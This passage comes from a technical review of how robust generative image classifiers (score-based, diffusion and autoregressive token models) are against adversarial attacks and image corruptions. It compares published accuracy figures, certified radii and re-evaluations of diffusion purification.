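The attack was projected gradient descent on the classifier's loss, which requires the gradient of each class's log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. The solver takes many steps, and storing all of them would use too much memory, so Zimmermann's group computed the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards in time. The log-likelihood also contains derivatives of the network, so its gradient contains second derivatives, which add to the computation. The group checked the gradient against numerical estimates.

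One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a Tesla V100 graphics processor. At that rate, ten steps of the attack take 15 hours, so the evaluation covered only 216 images. The attack made the classifier mislabel all of them, both with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5.

The small sample hardly weakens this result. If the true robust accuracy were 1.4% or more, a random sample of 216 images would include at least one that was still classified correctly under attack about 95% of the time. A stronger attack could not have lowered the measured robust accuracy, which was already 0%.

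For comparison, the paper lists a robust discriminative network by Rebuffi's group with accuracies of 82.32% under ℓ∞ and 66.56% under ℓ2. These two figures are swapped. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports 66.56% for the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, and the leaderboard paper *RobustBench* (2020) gives 82.32% for the ℓ2 bound of 0.5. The 82.32% figure belongs to a different network, with a clean accuracy of 95.74%, which *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also attributes to Rebuffi's group. The table shows the corrected figures.

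| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary discriminative network | 94.78% | – | 0% |
| Rebuffi's network for ℓ∞ | 92.23% | 66.56% | – |
| Rebuffi's network for ℓ2 | 95.74% | – | 82.32% |

Both of Rebuffi's networks used adversarial training. The score-based classifier thus did no better under ℓ2 than an undefended network. Adversarial training has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, and the best has 75.28% accuracy under the ℓ∞ bound and 93.6% on clean images.

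The experiment did not include a likelihood detector, so the 0% applies only to the classifier. The attack was designed only to change the label, so some of the altered images may have had unusually low likelihoods that a detector would have caught.

### Explanations that the result weakens

Earlier generative classifiers for photographs were inaccurate, modelled images badly, or gave high likelihoods to images that belong to no class. These defects could have explained their fragility. If any one of them were the whole explanation, fixing it should have made the classifiers somewhat more robust. The score-based classifier fixed the first two, and Zimmermann's group tested for the third with blended images, to which Glow had given higher likelihoods than real photographs.

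They took 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images and computed the likelihood of 24 blends along the line between each pair. On average, the likelihood fell towards the middle of the line, so the blends were less likely under this model than the photographs, as one would want. They concluded that high likelihoods for blends can't explain the model's lack of robustness.

That conclusion is sound, but the test also changed the images far more than an attacker does. From the pixel variances given earlier, two random CIFAR-10 photographs are about 19.5 apart in ℓ2 distance. An attack bounded at 0.5 covers less than 3% of that distance. If the 24 blends are evenly spaced, neighbouring blends are about 4% apart, so the whole attack takes place before the second point on the curve. A model can give low likelihoods to images halfway between a frog and a truck and still change its label close to the frog.

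The better likelihood might even reduce robustness. By the rough estimate used for FlowGMM, going from 3.5 to 3.11 bits per dimension raises the factor by which the network stretches space from about 94 to about 123. To get a better likelihood, the model must concentrate its density more tightly around real images, which makes the latent vector more sensitive to small changes, though that sensitivity doesn't determine how fast the difference between two classes' likelihoods changes.

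The model still assigned higher likelihoods to smooth images, and blurring photographs raised their likelihoods but lowered the classifier's accuracy. Zimmermann's group suggests that the model favors smooth images because natural images have much more energy in coarse patterns than in fine ones. This bias mostly cancels when classes are compared, so it probably doesn't explain the wrong labels.

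### The hypotheses that remained

Zimmermann and his co-authors offer two possible reasons why digits were different. One is that the squared pixel distance ABS relies on suits MNIST but matches human perception badly on photographs. That distance also made ABS's guaranteed minimum perturbation possible, whereas the likelihood from the differential equation has no such guarantee, even for tiny changes.

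The other is the size of the latent space. After testing ABS, Chen, Xie and Zhu suggested that a robust generative classifier needs a small one. The score-based model's latent vector has 3,072 numbers, as many as the image.

Zimmermann's group tested neither idea. The two are hard to separate in the digit results because ABS has both a short code and a squared-distance score. The deep Bayes classifier GBZ also had a short code, and an adaptive attack still broke it, so a short code is not enough by itself, though it might still be necessary.

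### Changes that no attacker chose

Image changes caused by blur, fog or a new camera aren't chosen to fool the classifier, as an attacker's are, so testing on images with these changes measures average rather than worst-case performance.

Zimmermann's group ran their classifier on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression at several strengths. They used only a random tenth of the dataset because of the computation required.

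| Classifier | Clean images | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 76.24% | 75.71% |
| WideResNet-28-12 | 95.42% | 74.42% | 80.21% |
| ResNeXt29 with AugMix | 95.83% | 89.09% | 90.51% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial augmentation | 94.93% | 92.17% | 92.53% |

The score-based classifier has higher average accuracy across all corruptions than the plain WideResNet, but only because of the three kinds of noise. If the average covers the usual 15 types of corruption, its accuracy on the noisy images works out to about 78%, compared with 51% for the WideResNet. Training a network to remove noise prepares it for noisy images, so this is little evidence that generative classification itself helps. On the other corruptions, the WideResNet was 4.5 points better.

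The last two networks trained on images altered in many ways and beat both of the others by a wide margin. In preliminary experiments, the score-based classifier reached about 83% when trained on similar images, well below those two networks.

### Spurious cues

The evidence for generative classifiers is better when the problem is a misleading cue. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that they did better on all five benchmarks, including the birds and faces described earlier. Two others were tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data (90.8% accuracy, against 78.3% for the best discriminative method) and satellite photographs from a later period (35.8% against 31.8% in the worst region). On the fifth, an autoregressive language model classified online comments as toxic or not and reached 61.4% in its worst group, against 58.1%.

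For images, their classifier scores each class by a diffusion model's error in predicting noise, averaged over 100 noise samples. It works on a compressed version of the image, 32 × 32 × 4 numbers from a pretrained encoder. They did not test it against adversarial attacks. They list the work of Zimmermann's group among studies that found better adversarial robustness, although the main result of that work was the opposite.

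To find out where the advantage comes from, they also trained a discriminative model of the same design on the comments to predict the text as well as the label. Its accuracy in the worst group stayed at about 35%, so learning to model the input was not enough, and the advantage came from classifying with p(x|y).

A small artificial problem shows why. Each example has a core feature, centred on +1 or −1 depending on the class, with standard deviation 0.15. It also has a spurious feature that agrees with the class 90% of the time, and over a thousand features of pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, models each class as a Gaussian and gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, then with unlimited data the weights are

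core: 2 / 0.15² = 88.9
spurious: 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4

The generative classifier nearly ignores the spurious feature because that feature varies more within a class than the core feature does. When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6, the weight on the core feature fell to 5.6, and the generative classifier did worse than its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression, on both ordinary and misleading examples. The generative classifier's advantage therefore depends on the core feature being the most consistent one.

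The same rule may help an attacker. Suppose we add a faint feature to the problem, centred on +0.01 or −0.01 with standard deviation 0.005. Its weight is 0.02 / 0.005² = 800. A typical example of the positive class scores 88.9 from the core feature and 8 from the faint one, and its label changes when the total falls below zero. That takes a shift of 1.09 in the core feature alone, but only 0.12 in the faint one. The example with the faint feature shifted would be more than 20 standard deviations from the mean of either class, so a likelihood detector would reject it, but the classifier would still return the wrong label. In photographs, small differences between neighbouring pixels could act as faint features, since they vary little.

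### Classifiers that score tokens

Newer autoregressive models predict tokens instead of pixels. An encoder first turns the image into tokens, which are entries from a fixed codebook, and the model then predicts them one after another or in groups.

Chen, Inouye and Gao tested the visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which describes an image with 680 tokens from coarse to fine. They used 100 ImageNet classes and several collections of unusual images, with only 10 images per class. Their improved version reached 89.32% accuracy on ordinary photographs, close to the 90.30% of a diffusion classifier, with 89 times less computation. But on sketches it reached only 34.0%, against 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for a ResNet-50. They concluded that diffusion classifiers are probably robust to unusual images because they are trained on noisy images, not because they are generative.

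Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, give a reason to doubt this. They suspected that the fixed token order was the problem, because a model that always uses the same order may base its decision on a few parts of the object. They used RandAR, which can predict an image's 256 tokens in any order, and averaged the log-likelihood over 20 random orders, using the same orders for every class. Going from one random order to 20 raised the smaller RandAR model's accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9% on ImageNet photographs and from 28.9% to 40.9% on sketches.

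The table compares larger models, all trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 is a discriminative baseline here, with a linear classifier on top of its features.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Art and cartoons | Sketches | Gaussian noise | JPEG | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 82.7% | 48.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 34.5% |
| Diffusion (DiT) | 77.2% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
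| VAR | 63.0% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 14.6% | 33.6% | 9.0% |
| RandAR, 20 orders | 81.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% | 65.2% | 75.1% | 23.3% |

RandAR beats the diffusion classifier in every column, so a classifier can get this kind of robustness without diffusion-style training on noisy images. The comparison isn't completely clean, because Sudakov and his co-authors also added noise to the encoder's output when they trained RandAR. The images in ImageNet-A are unaltered photographs, selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so accuracy on them is not robust accuracy, even though the dataset's creators call them "natural adversarial examples".

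The results on real-world shifts depend heavily on the set-up. On the tissue slides from a new hospital, Sudakov's larger RandAR model reached 76.3%. Their diffusion classifier reached 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, whereas Li, Kumar and Pathak had measured 90.8% for a diffusion classifier on the same benchmark. On CelebA, RandAR reached 63.9% in the worst group, above the 45.3% of Sudakov's best discriminative baseline but below the 68.9% that Li, Kumar and Pathak had obtained with a discriminative ResNet.

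The trade-off between image realism and accuracy from the earlier sections reappeared in VAR. As Chen's group moved from the smallest to the largest model, the generated images became more realistic, but accuracy fell from 83.30% to 64.96%. They think larger models predict the finer tokens so well from the coarser ones that even a wrong label hardly matters. RandAR's accuracy instead rose with size, from 78.0% to 81.3%.

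A better estimate of the likelihood also isn't always a better score for classification. The proper way to combine several token orders is to average the likelihoods and then take the logarithm. Sudakov's group got 76.0% accuracy that way and 81.3% by averaging the logarithms, which gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. For the diffusion classifier, weighting all noise levels equally gave 75.1%, while the weights that bound the likelihood gave 66.3%.

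Neither group attacked its token-based classifier. Chen, Inouye and Gao did find that adding a small amount of random noise to the encoder's output changed 69% of the tokens and noticeably changed the likelihood, although the decoded picture looked almost the same. Searching for the worst change would be a much stronger test than adding random noise. The encoder's output is rounded to codebook entries, which blocks ordinary gradients, but Athalye and colleagues got past a similar obstacle in PixelDefend with a differentiable approximation, so the rounding alone is unlikely to protect these classifiers.

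## Diffusion classifiers that average over noise, and how far their robustness holds

A diffusion model can classify an image without an exact likelihood by comparing its noise-prediction errors under different class labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. It labelled 35.94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, where the exact-likelihood classifier had scored 0%. Accuracy rose to 75.67% when they first adjusted each image to make it more likely.

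### Classifying by noise-prediction error

The noisy version of an image x at noise level t is

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and α_t and σ_t are fixed in advance. The network ε_θ receives x_t, the noise level and a class label y, and predicts ε. The diffusion loss for that label is

L(x, y) = average over t and ε of w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

The weights w_t set how much each noise level counts. The classifier returns the label with the smallest loss, and its probabilities are

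p(y|x) = exp(−L(x, y)) / Σ exp(−L(x, y′))

This is Bayes' rule for equally common classes, with −L in place of the log-likelihood. Under the likelihood weighting, −L is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the class probabilities are correct only if the gap between the two is the same for every class.

Chen and colleagues use every noise level but draw only one noise sample at each, because extra samples improved neither accuracy nor robustness. Skipping noise levels hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy considerably.

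Testing ten labels separately took 9.76 seconds per image on one GPU. To save time, Chen's group changed the network's last layer so that one pass predicts the noise for all ten labels. With ordinary diffusion training, this network reached only 60% accuracy because its predictions for different labels were almost identical. Its loss and the quality of its generated images nearly matched the original network's, so once again a model fit images well while barely using the label. The group solved the problem by training the new network to copy the original's prediction for every label.

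### Making the image more likely first

The complete defence, called the Robust Diffusion Classifier, adjusts the image before classifying it. It looks for a nearby image x̂ that the diffusion model finds more likely:

minimise L(x̂) subject to ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ η

L(x̂) is the diffusion loss without a label, since the correct label is unknown at this stage. With η = 8/255, the defence can move each colour value as far as the attacker could. It takes five gradient steps:

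1. Draw one noise level and one noise sample at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that draw alone.
3. Add the gradient to a running total, so that earlier steps keep some influence.
4. Move the image along the total, and pull back any value that has moved more than η.

The idea is that an adversarial image usually lies close to a real image of its true class, so raising p(x) will probably also raise p(x|y) for that class. On 100 test images, robust accuracy rose and then fell as η grew. Chen's group suggests that a small η leaves the image in the region the attacker chose, while a large η can move it into another class.

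PixelDefend worked on a similar principle, and an attack that approximated its repair step defeated it. The Robust Diffusion Classifier also changes the classifier that comes after the repair.

### Results on 512 images

Chen and colleagues tested on 512 random CIFAR-10 test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They also used StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

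| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Exact-likelihood classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion loss alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Likelihood step, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
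| Likelihood step, then diffusion loss | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The diffusion loss alone does about half as well under ℓ∞ attacks as the network trained for that bound, but it does better than that network under ℓ2 attacks. The complete defence is strong under both, although it never trained on adversarial images.

Most of the ℓ∞ robustness comes from the likelihood step. When an ordinary discriminative network follows it, accuracy is already 71.68%, and replacing that network with the generative classifier adds only four points. A variant of the step, which averages each gradient over all noise levels instead of using one at random, suggests a larger role for the generative classifier. The table below gives ℓ∞ robust accuracy for both versions of the step, using the slower diffusion classifier that tests each label separately.

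| Gradient in the likelihood step | Ordinary network | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No likelihood step | – | 35.94% |
| Averaged over all noise levels | 2.34% | 73.24% |
| One random noise level | 71.68% | 80.07% |

With the averaged gradient, the diffusion classifier holds up while the ordinary network fails almost completely. This is the paper's best evidence that classifying by diffusion loss itself adds robustness. The jump from 2.34% to 71.68% is harder to interpret. Chen's group thinks the extra randomness smooths out the small regions where adversarial images lie, but randomness can also keep an attack from finding adversarial images that still exist.

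The best network in *VanillaBench* had 75.28% robust accuracy at the same bound. The network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), which needs a diffusion model only during training, reached 72.03%, with 95.13% on clean images. The diffusion classifier's 75.67% is therefore close to the best conventional result, but the classifier takes 1.43 seconds per image instead of about 0.01. The 75.67% was measured on 512 images, so its margin of sampling error is about 3.7 points either way.

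### Which noise levels count

The exact-likelihood classifier and the diffusion classifier both apply Bayes' rule to a diffusion model's nominal estimate of p(x|y). They behave so differently partly because the diffusion classifier's score probably doesn't estimate the likelihood at all.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tested different weights on the same 512 images. They write the loss in terms of the squared error between the clean image and the network's reconstruction of it from a copy with noise of standard deviation σ.

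| Weight on the error at noise level σ | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The weight used in training | 94.92% |
| A bell curve in log σ | 93.75% |
| 1/σ | 90.23% |
| (σ² + σ_d²) / (σ² σ_d²) | 88.67% |
| The same at every level | 85.76% |
| The likelihood weighting | 44.53% |

The training weight is the product of the second and fourth weights in the table. The bell curve reduces the influence of very weak and very strong noise.

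The likelihood weighting is (σ_{t+1} − σ_t) / σ_{t+1}³. If the steps between noise levels are proportional to σ, the weight is proportional to 1/σ², so an error at σ = 0.01 counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error at σ = 1. The invented example below has two labels and three noise levels.

| Noise level σ | Error under "cat" | Error under "dog" | Likelihood weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
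| 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the total is 36.5 for "cat" and 38.4 for "dog", so the classifier returns "cat". With the likelihood weights, the totals are 5,830 and 5,721, and it returns "dog" because a difference of 0.02 in reconstructing the finest detail outweighs the differences at all the coarser levels.

Clean accuracy in the robustness tests was 93.55%, which the likelihood weighting could hardly have produced, so the tests almost certainly used weights close to the training ones. With such weights, −L is not a lower bound on log p(x|y). The formula still has the form of Bayes' rule, but exp(−L) is a score computed from a generative model's errors, not a density.

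The weighting that follows the log-likelihood most closely gives by far the worst classifier. This also undermines one of the explanations in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, that skipping noise levels hurts robustness because the loss then follows the log-likelihood less closely. Sudakov and colleagues had already found that the likelihood weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, though by less.

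### How averaging over noise limits an attacker

The other difference is that the diffusion loss averages over noise. If a function of one number jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, an arbitrarily small change in its input can change its output by 1. Averaging the function over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns the jump into a slope no steeper than 0.4/σ. When σ = 0.5, changing the input by 0.03 changes the average by at most 0.024, but when σ = 0.01, the same input change can change it by as much as 0.87.

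Chen and colleagues apply this idea to the diffusion classifier. The gradient of a neural network can be arbitrarily large, so they rewrite the gradient of the averaged error in terms of the Gaussian density of the noise, whose gradient is bounded. For an image with D values between 0 and 1 and T noise levels, they prove that a perturbation δ changes the probability of any class by at most

(1 / (2√2)) · Σ_t w_t / (σ_t T) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · ‖δ‖₂

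A function with such a bound is called Lipschitz, and the factor multiplying ‖δ‖₂ is its Lipschitz constant. Each noise level contributes w_t/σ_t to this constant, so the lowest noise levels loosen the bound most, and the likelihood weighting gives them the largest weights. Noise with σ = 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, less than the 8 steps an attacker may use, while noise with σ = 0.5 is about 128 steps and hides the perturbation.

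This plausibly explains why a likelihood is a poor score for a robust classifier. A good likelihood requires precise predictions of fine detail, which an attacker can alter almost invisibly. The exact-likelihood calculation has even less protection, because it follows a fixed path from the image itself, with only the tiny uniform noise that prevents density spikes.

The comparison between the two classifiers is not controlled, however. They used different networks, and the test of the weights measured only clean accuracy. Running the same network with likelihood weights and with training weights under the same attack would show how much of the robustness comes from the weights.

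Smoothing alone also can't explain the results. The Lipschitz bound holds for any network whose outputs are clipped to the range of pixel values, however badly it was trained. When Chen and colleagues instead trained their ten-label network with an ordinary classification loss on its class probabilities, it reached 82.48% accuracy on clean test images but 0% robust accuracy. It could no longer remove noise or generate recognisable images.

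An experiment by Huang and colleagues also suggests that learning to remove noise matters. They improved adversarial training by pulling a classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model, which raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. Using features from a network trained only to classify noisy images instead lowered it to 62.62%.

### Certified radii

A certified radius is a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. If the correct class has probability p_A, the next most probable class has p_B, and the Lipschitz constant is K, the radius is at least

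(p_A − p_B) / 2K

because the two probabilities can each move by at most K times the distance. For the diffusion classifier, the radius can't exceed 0.39 even when p_A = 1 and p_B = 0. In practice, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 0.0002 on CIFAR-10.

That guarantee rules out almost no attacks, because an ℓ2 distance of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one step in a single colour value, and digital images store only whole steps. Giving every noise level the same weight raised the average guaranteed distance to 0.009, a little over two steps in one value. Ignoring all noise levels with σ up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156, but Chen's group warns that this may reduce the true robustness, because the classifier then receives only very noisy images.

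The certified radius is too small for the theorem to support the 35.94% or 75.67% figures. The classifier may still be robust beyond that radius, because the proof assumes that its output changes at the maximum rate all the way along the perturbation.

The much larger certified figures in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* belong to a different classifier, which uses a general method called randomised smoothing:

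1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image 10,000 times.
2. Classify each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Calculate a lower limit p_A for the share of copies that get this label, allowing for sampling error.

The guaranteed radius is then σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the same Φ⁻¹ as in the bound for the concentric spheres. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

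The classifier must handle very noisy images, so Chen's group derived a version of the diffusion loss for such images. The method estimates the clean image once, without a label. Then, for each label, it adds more noise and measures how far the network's reconstruction is from that estimate.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Certified at ℓ2 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
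| Denoising, then a discriminative network | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The discriminative network in the second row had extra training data. The two methods are fairly close, so most of the guarantee comes from voting over noisy copies, which works with any classifier that handles noise well. The diffusion classifier itself adds about six points at the smaller radii.

These guarantees don't cover the ℓ∞ results either, because changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the table. Chen and colleagues also consider the benefit mainly theoretical, because the method takes so much computation.

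### The optimum with 100% robust accuracy

Chen and colleagues also argue that the classifier would be fully robust if its diffusion model estimated density accurately. They derived the diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on a finite set of images and attacked the classifier built from it. Its robust accuracy was 100% under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. They therefore attribute the 35.94% to the imperfections of real models.

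The lowest-loss model has an explicit formula. Given a noisy image, it computes how probable it is that each stored image of class y was the source, and averages the stored images using these probabilities. The score of class y is then

−(average over t and ε of (α_t / σ_t²) ‖x − m_y(x_t)‖²)

where m_y(x_t) is that average image. At low noise levels, which carry the most weight, one stored image dominates, and the score becomes the squared distance to the nearest stored image of the class.

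The stored images included the test images, so after an attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the original image is still in storage, at most 1.74 away in Euclidean distance. An image of another class can be nearer only if it is within 3.48 of the original, and two random CIFAR-10 photographs are about 19.5 apart. The classifier in effect looks up the answer, so a score of 100% is little evidence of good density estimation.

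A model that reduced its training loss to the minimum would memorise the training set. It would then be close to a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which works on handwritten digits but poorly on photographs. Training that far would probably make the classifier worse.

### How thoroughly the defence was attacked

The 35.94% figure for the diffusion loss alone is more reliable, because AutoAttack can follow that classifier's gradients directly. Repeated estimates of those gradients had an average cosine similarity of 98.48%, where 100% means the same direction, so the gradients hardly depend on the random draws.

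The likelihood step makes the complete defence harder to attack because it is itself a gradient calculation, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives and a great deal of memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the same kind of approximation that had defeated PixelDefend. Here it computes gradients as if the likelihood step left the image unchanged.

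The comparison of BPDA with exact gradients covered only a version of the defence with one likelihood step instead of five. Robust accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images out of 512. This is good evidence that BPDA works about as well as exact gradients for one step, but its approximation error could build up over five.

A separate adaptive attack looked for images that are both misclassified and already likely, so that the likelihood step would leave them mostly unchanged. It used three weights for the likelihood and counted a success if any of them worked. Robust accuracy was 77.54%, higher than under BPDA. One of the three weights was zero, which makes the attack nearly the same as the ordinary one, so the three together should have been at least about as effective. The adaptive attack's search was probably weaker.

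Other results have the same problem. Under a feature-matching attack, which had defeated the deep Bayes detector, the defence scored 90.04%, slightly above its clean accuracy of 89.85%. Under the pixel-shifting attack, the diffusion loss alone scored exactly its clean accuracy, so the attack changed no labels. Either these classifiers are perfectly robust to small shifts, or the attack failed for technical reasons. Repeating it with larger shifts would help to tell which, since any classifier must fail once the shifts are large enough.

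All of these tests come from the group that designed the defence. The Robust Diffusion Classifier is also ineligible for the RobustBench leaderboard because it uses both randomness and an optimisation loop at test time. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences with either feature because adaptive attacks often break them and evaluating them fairly takes more work.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports even higher robust accuracy for a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model fine-tuned here to predict noise in adversarial images with the correct label as the prompt. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 82.81% under ℓ∞ attacks and 86.05% under ℓ2 attacks, both with a bound of 0.05.

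These figures are hard to believe as measures of worst-case robustness. The ℓ2 bound is 0.05, a tenth of the usual 0.5. The ℓ∞ bound is also 0.05, which is larger than the usual 8/255 and allows an ℓ2 change of up to 2.77 in a 32-by-32 color image, about 55 times the ℓ2 bound. Yet it lowered accuracy by only three points. In the tests by Chen's group, going from an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 to an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allowed ℓ2 changes only 3.5 times as large, but accuracy fell from 76.95% to 35.94%. The ℓ∞ attack on the fine-tuned model probably missed many adversarial images.

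The reasoning behind the method is also weak. Small perturbations should supposedly matter little because the classifier only compares losses under different labels, but every generative classifier compares scores between labels, including those that attackers have defeated completely.

### The re-evaluation of diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is a different defence that also relies on a diffusion model and randomness. DiffPure, its best-known version, adds noise to an image, removes it again with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary discriminative classifier. The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, but later evaluations found much lower accuracy.

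Memory was the main obstacle for these evaluations, because denoising takes many steps and an exact gradient has to pass through all of them. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) store only the image from each step and recompute the steps one at a time when calculating the gradient. This keeps memory use constant regardless of the number of steps, but roughly doubles the computation. They also purify each attacked image 50 times and average the predictions, so that the result doesn't depend on a single random draw.

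*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) lists three other re-evaluations. In one, the attacker knows the random draws the defence will use. The table gives the results, though the set-ups differ in detail.

| Attack on diffusion purification | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Exact gradients, Chen and colleagues | 44.53% |
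| Re-evaluations cited by Liu and Wei | 46.84%, 45.83% |
| Exact gradients, Du and colleagues | 41.76% |
| BPDA, Du and colleagues | 86.08% |
| Attacker knows the random draws | 16.8% |

BPDA, also the main attack behind the 75.67%, overstated the robustness of purification by more than 44 points. Du and colleagues found a larger drop for purification with an energy-based model, another kind of generative model. Its designers had measured 54.90% robust accuracy with BPDA, but an attack using exact gradients reduced a slightly modified version to 6.08%.

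BPDA's approximation may be much better for the Robust Diffusion Classifier than for purification. BPDA assumes that the defence returns nearly the same image, and Liu and Wei show that purification doesn't. In their tests, an attacked image was at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.08 from the original, and purification increased that distance to about 3.64. The likelihood step can't change any colour value by more than 8/255, so its output stays within an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 of its input. Together with the close agreement at one step, this suggests that exact gradients through all five steps would not lower the classifier's 75.67% robust accuracy as drastically as they lowered purification's.

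Liu and Wei trace the apparent robustness of purification to two sources. When they held the random draws fixed, purification shrank the region around an image from an ℓ2 radius of 1.00 to 0.24, which does weaken perturbations. The rest of the apparent robustness came from randomness, which misdirected the attack even when the attack averaged gradients over many draws.

The likelihood step also draws a random noise level each time, which raised the ordinary network's result from 2.34% to 71.68%. Chen's group found that averaging the gradient over up to ten draws didn't strengthen their attack on the complete defence, but Liu and Wei showed that averaging doesn't always remove the effect of randomness. Attacking the defence with its draws held fixed would separate the two sources. Recomputing steps as Du's group does could also make it practical to compute exact gradients through all five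 likelihood steps, although each step would still need second derivatives.
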